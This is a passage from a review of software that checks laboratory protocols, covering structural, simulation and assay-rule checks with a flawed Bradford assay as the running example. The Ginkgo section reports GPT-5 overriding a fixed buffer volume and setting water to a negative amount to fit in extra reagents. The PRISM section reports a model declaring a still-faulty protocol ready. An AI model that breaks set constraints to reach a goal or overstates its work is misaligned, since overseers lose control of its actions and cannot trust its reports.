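|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, unaided | 50.8% | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, the best unaided model | 64.9% | 45.4 |
| LabCompiler, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.9% | 46.9 |
| LabCompiler with stored experience | 77.6% | 54.0 |

The "stored experience" consists of notes that LabCompiler made after attempting 400 other protocols with planted errors and comparing its repairs with the correct versions. The underlying model did not change. The notes also helped with the 259 natural errors from student teams, where accuracy rose from 54.4% to 76.8% and the repair score from 45.8 to 55.5. This is good evidence that the lessons apply more widely, and not only to errors planted by the procedure used for both the practice and test protocols.

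Another experiment isolated the effect of repeated checking. On a sample of 400 protocols, a single attempt at diagnosis and repair scored 40.9, while the full cycle of checking and retrying scored 47.0. The cycle helped most with inconsistencies between distant steps, where it added 10.4 points, and least with missing steps, where it added 1.7. Like the stored notes, the cycle works on the text, so its gains don't show whether structure helps. Testing that would require giving the same model the same errors in prose and in graph form, which Li and colleagues did not do. Even a positive result might not apply to human readers.

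The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation, because a system gets credit for naming the type of error even if it has mislocated the error, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Every test protocol contained an error, so the results don't show how often LabCompiler would "repair" a correct protocol. A reviewer would need to know this rate before relying on LabCompiler, because an unnecessary repair can introduce a defect.

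LabCompiler is also much better at diagnosing errors than at repairing them. With stored experience, it recognised a missing step in 93.8% of the relevant cases, but its repairs for missing steps scored only 44.4. A reviewer would often do better to treat its finding as a warning and work out the correction with the protocol's author.

### Having scientists fill in the fields

Alternatively, scientists can provide the structured information from the start. With *Intent Parser*, they describe an experiment in Google Docs, using tables for the parts that software needs to process. The tool helps them link their terms to definitions in SynBioHub, a shared repository, and lets them choose from available protocols and request a run. They can add the formal details gradually.

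Researchers in SD2, a DARPA programme, used the tool to collect data from 80,208 samples over 181 experimental runs. This is good evidence that scientists will fill in structured tables when they can do so in a familiar word processor. These figures don't show how many mistakes the researchers made or whether colleagues found the tables easier to review.

A scientist filling in a table can check the bottle if the cell for a buffer's contents is empty, which a program converting old prose can't do. However, the tables describe an experiment's design and refer to existing protocols for the method, so someone still has to write those protocols in a form that software can use. If a language model fills in the tables instead of a scientist, much of the advantage disappears, because the model can invent a buffer's contents as easily in a table as in a sentence.

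## Automatic checks of units, quantities, order and equipment

Once a protocol is in a structured form, software can test parts of it without any knowledge of the assay. For example, it can calculate that 48 wells need more dye than the protocol prepares. These structural checks range from confirming that a field isn't empty to simulating a whole laboratory. The stronger checks find more, but people have to supply more information to run them. The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest.

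| Check | What it needs | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | A list of fields for each action | Whether every field has a value of the right kind | A wrong value of the right kind |
| Units | A unit with every quantity | Whether a duration is in units of time, and so on | 5 hours instead of 5 minutes |
| Materials defined before use | The starting materials, and what each step uses and makes | Whether each material exists when a step needs it | A material wrongly listed as a starting material |
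| Volume balance | Starting volumes, capacities and all transfers | Whether a container runs out or overflows | Liquid lost to evaporation or left in tips |
| Order and preconditions | What must be true before each action | Whether a device is open before a plate goes in, for example | Any precondition that nobody wrote down |
| Equipment limits | A description of the laboratory's devices | Whether a device exists and can do what the step asks | A setting that the device allows but the assay doesn't |
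| Simulation | A working model of the laboratory | Whether the run can finish without a physical failure | Chemistry and biology, and often the liquids |

### Fields, units and names

The weakest check compares each step with a schema, which lists the fields a step must have and the kind of value each field accepts. This check catches the missing unit in "incubate for 5" only if the schema requires a unit in the time field.

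A units check also tests whether the unit suits the field, so it would reject an incubation time of "5 µL". It can find some calculation mistakes too, such as adding a mass to a volume. But it accepts any value with the right kind of unit, so the 1.5 µL tube in the undergraduate class's protocol would pass.

The software keeps a list of available materials to check that each one exists before a step uses it. For the flawed Bradford protocol, the list starts with the nine lysates, the seven standards, the dye reagent and the plate. The pipetting step calls for "diluted lysate", which isn't on the list and which no earlier step has made, so the software reports an error. An author in a hurry could remove the error by adding "diluted lysate" to the starting materials instead of adding the dilution step. A reviewer can check for this by reading the list of starting materials, which is usually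 short, and asking whether each one will be in the laboratory before the run.

### Balancing the volumes

For every container, software can keep a running total of the liquid inside:

```
V(k) = V(k-1) - w(k) + a(k)
0 <= V(k) <= C
```

V(k) is the volume after step k, w(k) is the volume the step withdraws, a(k) is the volume it adds, and C is the container's capacity. Neither w(k) nor a(k) can be negative. If V(k) falls below zero, the step withdraws more than is available. If V(k) rises above C, the container overflows.

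The flawed Bradford protocol prepares 10 mL of dye reagent, or 10,000 µL, and withdraws 250 µL for each well:

| Wells filled | Dye left (µL) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 39 | 250 |
| 40 | 0 |
| 41 | −250 |
| 48 | −2,000 |

The volume first falls below zero at well 41. A program that stopped there would report a shortage of 250 µL, and an author who added exactly that much would get the same error at well 42. A program that continued to the last well would be more useful because it would report the full shortage of 2 mL.

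The upper limit would catch the 1.5 µL tube, since almost anything added to it would overflow. The Bradford wells would pass, because each receives 255 µL and a typical well in a 96-well plate holds more than 300 µL.

The software can calculate the balance only if it has the starting volumes. The protocol doesn't give the volume of each lysate, so the software can only report that the protocol needs 15 µL of each diluted lysate, and somebody has to check the tubes. The balance also treats every transfer as perfect. A pipette can't reach the last of the liquid in a reservoir, so a protocol with exactly 12 mL of dye would pass the check even though the robot might run short. A laboratory can allow for this by raising the lower limit from zero to the volume that the pipette leaves behind.

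Evaporation is harder to allow for in advance. *BioScript* (2018), a language by Ott, Loveless and colleagues, lets programs correct for it during the run. The language is for chips that move tiny droplets around a grid of electrodes. One sample program, for PCR, measures the droplet after each heating cycle and adds liquid if too much has evaporated.

### Order and equipment

Some actions are possible only when the equipment is in the right state. *PRISM* uses "seal the plate" as an example. A robotic arm has to fetch the plate and carry it to the sealing machine first. Some other devices have to open before a plate goes in and close before they start. To check this, the software needs a record of what each action requires and changes. It can then go through the protocol step by step and report the first action whose requirements aren't met.

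A check of equipment limits compares the protocol with a description of a particular laboratory. PRISM, a system that writes and tests protocols for robots, does this using MADSci, Argonne National Laboratory's software for coordinating laboratory robots. MADSci confirms that all required fields are present, that the laboratory has each robot named in the protocol, that the robot can perform the requested action and that the action has the arguments it needs. This would stop a protocol that calls for a centrifuge if the laboratory doesn't have one.

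### The defects that get through

These are the results for the six defects in the Bradford protocol, assuming that the schema requires units and that nobody has added "diluted lysate" to the starting materials:

| Defect | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Incubate for 5" | Caught | The duration has no unit |
| Lysate that nobody diluted | Caught | No step makes it |
| 10 mL of dye reagent | Caught | The balance ends 2 mL below zero |
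| 450 nm instead of 595 nm | Passes | It is a valid wavelength, and the plate reader can measure it |
| No zero-protein standard | Passes | All seven listed standards exist, and no rule requires another |
| Lysis buffer with detergent | Passes | The buffer exists, and the check doesn't consider its effect on the dye |

The checks find three of the six defects, for a recall of 0.5. A reviewer could easily see two of these in the pseudocode, and the third is the dye shortage. A simulation would not find a fourth, because a robot can read a plate at 450 nm.

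To find the other three, the software needs facts about the Bradford assay. Someone could write a schema just for this assay that requires a zero standard, but they would have to know that the assay needs one.

### BioScript and unsafe mixtures

BioScript's compiler, which turns a protocol into instructions for the chip, checks whether any step would mix materials that react dangerously. This check works on any protocol and requires no information about the experiment's purpose. It relies on the US Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's sorting of 9,800 chemicals into 68 groups by how they react.

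BioScript treats these groups as types, much as an ordinary programming language distinguishes numbers from text:

1. The compiler finds the groups for each material. A material can belong to several, and in the test protocols the average was about three.
2. When a step mixes two materials, the compiler looks up each pairing of their groups in a table of reactions.
3. If any pairing is hazardous, the compiler rejects the protocol before the chip runs it.
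4. Otherwise, the mixture takes on the groups of both ingredients and of anything they might produce. The compiler uses this longer list when a later step adds something else.

The mixture keeps the groups of its ingredients because some of each usually remains unreacted. If an acid and a base neutralise each other, for example, a little acid may remain in the tube, and the compiler accounts for it in the rest of the protocol.

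The table is deliberately conservative. If any chemical in one group is incompatible with any chemical in another, the compiler rejects every mixture of the two groups. It doesn't account for concentration, volume, temperature or pH, so it could presumably reject a harmless mixture of very dilute solutions. Scientists can override a rejection, as they must for experiments that require a hazardous reaction. A reviewer should ask whether anyone has used the override and why.

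Ott and colleagues tested the compiler on descriptions of five real incidents, including one in which somebody mixed two swimming-pool chemicals and produced a toxic gas. It rejected all five and accepted all 14 protocols known to be safe. The test was small, and the compiler was given the exact chemicals involved in each case. Ott and colleagues also proved that a protocol the compiler accepts will never produce an unsafe mixture, but the proof doesn't cover wrong entries in the table or mislabelled bottles.

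To check the Bradford protocol, the compiler would need the ingredients of the "lysis buffer", because it can't assign reactivity groups without them. Even if the author listed the Triton X-100, the protocol would probably pass, because the detergent interferes with the dye but doesn't make the mixture dangerous.

BioScript also prevents a protocol from using the same liquid twice. If an author writes `y = x`, the material moves to `y` and `x` no longer refers to anything, so a later instruction that uses `x` fails. A rule like this should catch mistakes such as the empty-tube error in BioCoder.

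Ott and colleagues intended BioScript to read like a recipe. Across seven assays, their BioScript versions had 65% fewer lines than versions in a form of BioCoder adapted for these chips. The shorter code should be quicker to review, but they wrote all the versions themselves and didn't test them on readers.

### BPL and its compiler errors

BPL, the Biology Protocol Language, combines several structural checks in one compiler. Bota Biosciences (2026), the biomanufacturing company that developed it, announced its release in June 2026. The results are the company's own claims, from the preprint *Towards autonomous biology* (2026), and have not been peer reviewed.

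According to the preprint, every quantity in BPL has a physical unit and every reagent has a declared physical form. The compiler also tracks the state of each container and rejects physically impossible operations. If the tracking covers volumes, BPL should catch the same three Bradford defects as the checks above. It would probably miss the other three, because nothing in this description refers to the requirements of a particular assay.

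Bota also built a pipeline, BPL-COGEN, to convert ordinary protocols into BPL. A 30-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned for this task, writes a first draft. The compiler lists the errors in the draft, and the model revises it until it passes. A pass is easier to interpret than approval from a second language model would be, because the compiler applies fixed rules and always returns the same result for the same text.

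However, the loop ends when the protocol compiles, even if it doesn't match the original. Bota's example of a vague instruction is "resuspend in an appropriate volume". If the compiler requires a volume, the model has to supply one that the author never wrote. BioPlanner's error loop had the same weakness, and BPL's stricter rules could make it worse by requiring more values.

BPL-COGEN scored 95.1 overall for fidelity to the originals on 300 papers from the journal *Nature Protocols*. The test was large, but papers in that journal tend to be much more detailed than a laboratory's own notes, so they probably leave fewer gaps to fill. Because the score measures fidelity, accurately copying a mistake from the original also raises it.

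Bota also reports two laboratory tests. One built a set of DNA constructs that produce green fluorescent protein, and the other transferred a chemical separation method from one type of liquid chromatography to a faster type. In both, the preprint reports, a single BPL protocol gave reproducible results whether people worked by hand or had help from a liquid-handling robot. This supports the claim that BPL protocols are portable. Showing that the compiler catches mistakes would require planting errors in good protocols and counting how many of the flawed protocols it rejects, as well as how many correct ones.

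### Simulating the laboratory

The simplest simulators run a robot's script without the robot. Opentrons' simulator does this for its Python scripts and lists the commands the robot would carry out. This is an easy way to find mistakes that would stop the script. But *PRISM* points out that when earlier projects used language models to write robot scripts, standard simulators like this caught syntax errors and missed physical failures. The simulator may also miss the dye shortage, because a script doesn't have to state how much dye is in the reservoir.

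PRISM's own simulation is much more detailed. Researchers at Argonne and the University of Chicago built a three-dimensional model of a real laboratory, including a pipetting robot, a robotic arm, a thermocycler, a plate reader and machines to seal and unseal plates. MADSci sends the simulated robots the same commands it would send to the real ones. The simulation reports an error in any of these cases:

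- Two objects collide when they shouldn't.
- The arm tries to pick up a plate that isn't there.
- The arm tries to put down a plate when it isn't holding one.
- A command requires a robot to move beyond its reach.

Each error message describes the problem in English and names the objects involved. PRISM passes the message to the language model that wrote the commands, and the model tries again.

PRISM first uses language models to plan the experiment. One finds a procedure online, another turns it into structured steps, a third looks for missing information and inconsistent volumes, and a fourth makes corrections. The researchers tested the planning with five models on a PCR protocol, allowing up to three rounds of correction. GPT-5 did best, with a perfect score when the instructions gave exact volumes and layouts. However, the reference answer was one of GPT-5's own protocols, so the comparison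 may have favoured it, even though a biologist had checked the reference. Some of the plans from Claude and Gemini models got worse during revision, as the models added redundant steps or changed correct actions.

In the next test, six models had to convert the steps from English into robot commands. GPT-5's first attempt was correct. The other five models omitted the commands to open the thermocycler and the plate reader before inserting a plate, which could have damaged the equipment. Their first attempts were otherwise fairly good. The F1 scores, which here measure agreement with the correct sequence of commands, ranged from 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 1.0 for GPT-5.

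| Attempts needed to pass the simulation | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

When an error message reported one closed device, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also fixed the same mistake elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only the reported case, so the next run failed at the next closed device. All six models tested date from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

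Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's final protocol passed every check in the simulation but did not remove the seal from the plate before reading it. The simulation reported no physical error because the arm could put a sealed plate into the reader without hitting anything. A researcher pointed out the missing step, and the model added it on its fourth attempt. A simple precondition that the plate be unsealed before this type of reading would have caught the mistake without a three-dimensional model, but nobody had written that precondition.

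The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the simulation. They gave it a plan that would put two plates in the plate reader at once and asked it to review its own commands. It found the conflict, created another while fixing it, fixed that too and declared the protocol ready, but the commands still put plates into closed devices and turned some plates the wrong way round. This was one model on one difficult plan, but it is a good reason not to replace an external check with a model's review of its own work.

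All six models wrote correct robot commands at the first attempt for Cell Painting, a method that stains different parts of a cell. Cell Painting involves more pipetting than PCR but less coordination between robots. The models set "room temperature" to different values between 22 and 25 °C. The instructions also called for storing a plate at 4 °C indefinitely, but it was unclear from the documentation whether the incubator could do that. GPT-5 set the storage time to 24 hours and added a note for the researcher to adjust it. The other models left the storage for the researcher to set up and added a note about this. These notes help a reviewer by identifying the choices that the software made or couldn't make.

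The team then ran PRISM's PCR protocol on the real robots. The test wells showed strong signals and the control wells did not, similar to the results when a scientist did the experiment by hand. The team did not run the Cell Painting protocol because the laboratory lacked a plate washer and a suitable microscope. The evidence from real equipment is therefore limited to one fairly simple experiment.

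PRISM's simulation doesn't model liquids, so it can't predict an air bubble, a missed well or contamination from a reused pipette tip. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, distinguish between the conditions a system commands, those that occur and those the instruments observe. A check before the run can test only the commands. PRISM's developers still have a researcher review every protocol after the simulation, partly because a model might change the science while fixing a physical problem.

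Chemists have used a similar combination. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes a system in which language models translate published procedures into XDL and simulate them on virtual hardware. Another model then checks the translation against the source and corrects it. This check could catch translations that run in simulation but differ from the source, which a loop that stops once the simulation succeeds would miss.

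### Validation in the OpenAI and Ginkgo experiments

The largest practical test of structural checks so far may be OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots over six months. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. Across six rounds, the robots ran 480 GPT-5-designed plates, each with 384 wells.

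GPT-5 didn't write the robots' instructions. Ginkgo's staff wrote those, and GPT-5 supplied a structured design that specified what should go into each well. A schema written with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, then tested each design at three levels:

- For the plate, it checked the layout and the number and position of the controls.
- For each sample, it checked the number of replicates.
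- For the reagents, it checked that they were available and that their volumes were within the permitted range.

The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail. The schema could require controls because Ginkgo's staff had written it for this one kind of experiment. A similar schema for the Bradford assay could require the zero-protein standard.

Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates, about 0.4%. Each reaction was supposed to total 20 µL: 2 µL of a basic buffer, 2 µL of DNA, 5 µL of cell extract and 11 µL for everything that GPT-5 could vary. The first flaw arose when GPT-5 tried to override the 2 µL of buffer to make room for more reagents, and the reactions came to more than 20 µL. The team then added a rule to the schema to prevent this.

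Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports what may be the same incident. Joy Jiao of OpenAI told the magazine that GPT-5 had fit in extra reagents by setting the amount of water to a negative number. Ginkgo's technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume. The case shows why a volume-balance check must reject negative transfers. If a design has 13 µL of reagents, −2 µL of water and 9 µL of other components, the total adds up to 20 µL, but the well would actually receive 22 µL.

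The second flaw was that GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Every well on the plate ended up with only glucose and ribose, and none produced protein. An example design in Ginkgo Bioworks' *ginkgo-automation-cfps*, the project's published code, gives the amount of one reagent as 2900.0, with no unit. If that means nanolitres, the correct conversion is 2.9 µL and the faulty one is 0.0029 µL. A check that only tests whether the value is a number would accept either. In a language that attaches units to quantities, software can do the conversion itself, which prevents this mistake.

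The 0.4% is probably a minimum, because it covers only designs that had already passed the schema, and the team found the two flaws after running the plates. A plate that makes no protein is hard to overlook, but a smaller mistake could easily look like a poor recipe.

To rank the valid designs in the first three rounds, the researchers also had another language model criticise each one in the role of a senior scientist. It is unclear whether the criticism helped, because some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and recipes continued to improve in later rounds without scoring.

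People still prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and monitored the laboratory remotely. They also fixed a problem that checking the designs could not have found. In the early plates, replicates varied by more than 40%. GPT-5's notes drew attention to this, and Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand. They diluted some that the machines could not dispense accurately and changed others to stop solids from forming. Typical variation on a plate fell to 17%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the project needed human oversight to improve the protocol and handle reagents.

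## Automatic checks of the science in a protocol

An experiment can pass every structural check and still be worthless. Suppose a robot tests whether a drug kills cancer cells. Some wells should get the drug, and the control wells should get only the liquid that carries it. If the script adds the drug to the controls too, the volumes still balance and the robot finishes without an error. The treated cells look the same as the controls, and the scientist concludes that the drug does nothing.

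Software can catch this error only if somebody has written down what the experiment requires, in this case that control wells never receive the drug. Such a requirement is an assay rule. Experienced biologists follow many assay rules without thinking about them, so the rules often don't appear in the protocol.

### How AEGIS uses assay rules

Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, wrote down 22 assay rules and built a checker that applies them to scripts for the Opentrons OT-2 robot. Some of the team also worked on PRISM. The rules cover PCR, serial dilution, the Bradford assay, drug treatment of cells and general liquid transfers. These are four of the requirements:

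- Use a fresh tip between any PCR sample containing DNA and the no-template control, a reaction without DNA that should give no signal.
- Dispense Bradford standards from the lowest concentration to the highest, so that liquid left in the tip does less harm.
- Mix after each step of a serial dilution.
- Put the drug only in the treated wells.

Each rule is an entry in a JSON file. It has an identifier, a sentence in plain English, a severity, the assay it applies to and, in some cases, patterns to look for in the code. Adding another assay requires editing only this file, so a biologist could do it.

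The check is a single request to a language model. The model receives the rules, the protocol's Python code and a guide to Opentrons' commands, which covers, for example, when `transfer` changes tips. It has to identify the assay, go through the rules one by one, name the wells where the protocol breaks a rule, and finish with a pass or a fail. A reviewer can verify a warning quickly because it includes the rule and the wells involved.

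### What the rules changed

The team tested the checker on 24 scripts. They planted one bug in each of 13 and took the other 11, which were supposed to be correct, from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library. Two of those 11, both tutorials on serial dilution, turned out to have real bugs: they reused a tip when they shouldn't have. This may be the study's most persuasive result, because nobody planted these bugs and they were in the manufacturer's own teaching material.

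The adjusted scores below count the two tutorials as defective, which makes 15 defective scripts and 9 correct ones.

| Model | False alarms with the rules | F1 with the rules | False alarms without them | F1 without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 0.968 | 3 | 0.909 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 0.968 | 6 | 0.800 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1 | 0.968 | 8 | 0.789 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 0.938 | 8 | 0.789 |
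| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 0.909 | 8 | 0.789 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores show where the improvement came from:

- **With the rules**, it flagged all 15 defective scripts and 3 correct ones. Recall is 15/15, or 1, and precision is 15/18, or 0.833. F1 is 2 × 0.833 × 1 / (0.833 + 1), or 0.909.
- **Without the rules**, it again flagged all 15 defective scripts, but also 8 correct ones. Recall is still 1, precision falls to 15/23, or 0.652, and F1 falls to 0.789.

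Every model caught all 13 planted bugs with or without the rules, so the rules helped mainly by removing false alarms. Without the rules, o4-mini's published score was 0.800, but six false alarms and no missed bugs would give 0.833. Missing one of the two tutorial bugs would explain the difference.

F1 also makes performance look better than it is here, because most of the scripts were defective. A program that flagged all 24 would score 0.769. GPT-4o without the rules flagged 23 of the 24, including all 13 with planted bugs and ten of the eleven nominally correct ones.

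Setty and colleagues call the remaining false alarms harmless because a safety checker should err on the side of caution, but that seems too generous. The three best models each flagged one of the nine correct scripts. If that rate held in a laboratory where one script in ten was defective, a batch of 100 would produce ten real warnings and ten false ones. GPT-4o without the rules would produce about 80 false warnings for the same ten real ones, and people may start to ignore a checker like that.

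The rules also made the choice of model less important. With them, Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose weights are public, did as well as the best commercial models. It took about 57 seconds per script on a free service, compared with 6 seconds for GPT-4o, but this delay matters little when the run itself takes hours.

### Bugs hidden in loops and defaults

The team also tried the rules without a language model, using software that searched the code for fixed text patterns. The software missed five of the 15 defective scripts and scored 0.741, which implies that 10 of its 12 warnings were correct. Flagging every script would score higher, but most reviewers would much prefer the pattern search.

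Four of the five missed bugs depended on how the program ran. In some, a loop reused a tip because the script had left the tip setting at its default. In others, one part of the program took liquid from the wrong reservoir, which another part had defined. This invented line has a bug of the first kind:

```python
pipette.transfer(5, [dna_1, dna_2, dna_3, water], plate.wells()[:4])
```

The line doesn't mention tips, so a text search has nothing to find. A flat list of the same command makes Opentrons' single-tip default obvious:

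```text
pick up tip
take 5 uL from dna_1, dispense into A1
take 5 uL from dna_2, dispense into B1
take 5 uL from dna_3, dispense into C1
take 5 uL from water, dispense into D1
drop tip
```

The same tip goes into three DNA samples and then into the water for the control in D1. The control may now give a signal, and the scientist could waste days looking for the source of the contamination.

The study did not test whether a flat list would have exposed all the bugs that the pattern search missed, so what follows is inferred from how the formats work. A short program could read the list, record everything each tip has touched, and report when a tip carries DNA into the control. It would not have to interpret loops or defaults, because the simulator that produced the list would already have done so. A flat list is less certain to expose the reservoir bugs, because a step such as "Take 50 µL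 from reservoir 3" looks fine unless the list also states what reservoir 3 contains.

The program would also need information identifying D1 as the control. Authors often put that information in a comment or a variable name, and a flat list can omit both. The language models used such clues to identify the assay correctly for all 24 scripts. It would be safer for the author to label the control well in a separate field, so that the label stays with the well in every version of the protocol.

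### Limits of the AEGIS test

With only 24 scripts, a single false alarm changes the scores noticeably. The 95% intervals for the models with rules run from roughly 0.88 to 1.00. Most of the models were released in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may need the rules less.

A more serious limit is that each planted bug broke exactly one of the rules on the list. Setty and colleagues acknowledge this and call the test a measure of rule coverage. It shows that a model can apply a known rule to unfamiliar code, but not how often the checker would notice a mistake that no rule covers. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 found all eight bugs in three scripts that had two or three each, so it didn't stop at the first problem.

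No human reviewers took part, so the study can't show whether a biologist would have found the same bugs unaided or whether the warnings would have helped one work faster.

Reading the code also can't show what the robot will physically do. AEGIS therefore has a second part, a camera that monitors the pipette during the run. In tests on recorded images, it detected 23 of 36 planted failures, such as liquid left in the tip. It did worse with a smaller pipette, and in live runs its default setting missed all five incomplete transfers of water. It would therefore have difficulty checking the transfer of 5 µL of clear protein solution in the Bradford assay.

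### Can a language model just read the prose?

Converting a protocol to code may be unnecessary if a language model that finds scientific errors in code can also find them in prose. AEGIS partly supports this objection, since the benefit came from the rules and a model could apply many of them to ordinary sentences. LabCompiler already looks for errors in prose, and with its stored experience it correctly identified the type of 78% of planted errors.

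Without that kind of help, models have done poorly. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests built from about 27,000 published protocols. For the error test, a language model made small changes to correct text, such as altering a number, and biologists checked every item in the test set. The published scores imply that about half the items contained an error, so guessing would be right about half the time. The best of ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 65% of the time.

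The models failed in different ways. GPT-4-turbo found only 16% of the errors but, by calculation, flagged just 4% of the correct items. DeepSeek-R1 found 66% of the errors but flagged about 40% of the correct items. Reasoning step by step raised the share of errors GPT-4o found from 38% to 53%, but lowered the share of its warnings that were right from 75% to 68%. *BioProBench* appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026, but the models it tested are at least a year older than current ones.

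Giving a model related protocols for comparison seems to help. The *BioPro Project* website, run by the same group, lists 82% accuracy on the error test for the group's own agent, which can look up related protocols. If the agent could also look up the protocols used to make the test, part of that gain would come from finding the answers there.

Other tests on prose point the same way:

- **BioLP-bench** asks a model to find the mistake that would make an experiment fail and to ignore harmless changes. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 12.5% to 25% for four open models, none of them among today's strongest.
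- **TroubleshootingBench** uses 52 protocols that PhD scientists had followed in their own laboratories, with planted errors and a description of what went wrong. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), none of the models tested reached 36.4%. That was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, so most of the experts did no better.
- **ProtocolQA2** has 125 tasks in which experts changed something important, such as an incubation temperature. It is part of a larger benchmark that Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, designed to be harder than its predecessor. For the kinds of task that both benchmarks cover, models' accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on the new one.

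ProtocolQA2 and TroubleshootingBench both give the model the bad result as a clue. A reviewer approving a protocol before the run has no result to work from and doesn't know whether the protocol contains an error.

Newer models are better, but they still miss practical points. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal describes the typical failures in Sivakumar and colleagues' test of adapting protocols, which Singhal's company, Benchling, created. Models read results directly from measurements without accounting for calibration, or treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't. A model that ignores calibration could easily approve a Bradford protocol that lacks a zero standard.

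Dividing the protocol into fields doesn't solve the problem either. Shao and colleagues tested current models on protocols that already had separate fields for actions, objects and parameters.

| System | Defective protocols found | Correct protocols flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% |
| BioPRM | 80% | 9% |

BioPRM did best although it is built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that in its original form found only 9% of the defective protocols. BioPRM was trained on more than 22,000 labelled protocols made in much the same way as the test, so its lead might shrink on naturally occurring errors. Still, BioPRM and AEGIS both did well when given specific information about what counts as an error. AEGIS's rules have the advantage that a reviewer can read and disagree with them.

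None of these tests gives a model the same errors in both prose and a structured format, so they can't settle the objection. The objection seems largely right for a protocol that a person will carry out by hand, because a model with a good list of rules could probably check the prose well enough, and conversion would add work and new mistakes. It is weaker for robots, because a prose protocol seldom specifies when to change tips, and the PCR bug above exists only in the code.

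A formal language can also let software test some of the science without relying on a model's judgment. LABBench2 includes 14 tasks in which a model must plan how to join pieces of DNA. The model writes its reagents and steps in a small formal language, and a program computes whether they would produce the requested DNA. The program can do this because the DNA sequences and the enzymes largely determine the result. Software has no comparable way to calculate whether an unfamiliar buffer will interfere with a Bradford assay.

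### Fixed limits for equipment and a model for the science

*BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides checking between a language model and fixed rules. The system drafts a protocol, and the language model reviews it for scientific problems such as missing controls. The system then writes the robot code, and a rule engine compares every setting with the limits of 22 instruments. If the code breaks a limit, the controlling software blocks it and sends it back for correction.

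In simulation, 95.6% of BioProAgent's output complied with the equipment rules, compared with 21.0% for ReAct, a common design in which the model decides when to use its tools. ReAct had access to the same rule engine but often didn't use it. A laboratory that installs a checker should therefore make the check compulsory.

Code that complies with the equipment rules may still not do what the experiment needs. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for the code, it complied 99.5% of the time, mostly by keeping the code simple, but got only 30% of the parameters right, compared with 61% for BioProAgent. Correcting one problem can also cause another. In one published example, a draft called for spinning a sample at 25,000 g in a centrifuge with a limit of 15,000 g, and BioProAgent reduced the speed to the limit. This protects the centrifuge, but the weaker spin might leave the material in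 suspension, so a reviewer ought to know about the change.

Another language model gave BioProAgent's drafts an average score of 0.591 out of 1 for scientific quality. The average fell only slightly, to 0.563, without the scientific and equipment checks, but it fell to 0.403 when the system couldn't ask the user about an unclear request. At least on this measure, asking the scientist seems to have helped more than having a model review the science.

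### Assay rules for the Bradford protocol

Structural checks missed three of the six defects in the flawed Bradford protocol: the wrong wavelength, the missing zero standard and the detergent in the lysis buffer. The rules below are invented, but the first and third take their limits from Bio-Rad's manual.

| Rule | What the software needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the absorbance between 580 and 610 nm | The wavelength | Caught: 450 nm is outside the range |
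| Include a standard with no protein | The list of standards | Caught: the lowest is 125 µg/mL |
| Keep Triton X-100 at or below 0.05% in the diluted sample | The buffer's composition and the dilution | Caught only if the protocol gives both |

AEGIS reads only the robot's script, so it could apply the first rule only if the script included the wavelength.

The detergent rule is the hardest to apply. If the protocol just says "lysis buffer", the software has nothing to calculate. The buffer's composition therefore has to be a required field, so that leaving it empty stops the protocol. If the field is optional, the checker should at least report that it couldn't apply the rule, because a plain "pass" would hide the missing information.

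The rule also has to specify the dye product, because the suppliers' detergent limits differ. A sample with 0.07% detergent would be acceptable with Sigma-Aldrich's dye but not with Bio-Rad's.

Poorly worded rules can create false alarms. Dispensing the standards from low to high concentration matters when they share a tip, but the Opentrons script shown earlier uses a new tip for each solution, so the order makes little difference. A rule that ignored this would flag the order unnecessarily. A rule about shared tips should still catch the real problem in the script's last line, which uses one tip to add all the dye.

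With the three new rules and a required field for the buffer, the software would find all six defects. This is weak evidence of how well it would check other protocols, because whoever wrote the rules already knew what was wrong with this one. For example, if a lysate contained 20,000 µg/mL of protein, it would still be four times as concentrated as the strongest standard after the fivefold dilution, and the standard curve could not give a reliable result. None of the rules above would catch this, and a required field for the protein concentration might not help, because the author may not have measured it yet.

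## Do people find errors faster in structured formats than in prose?

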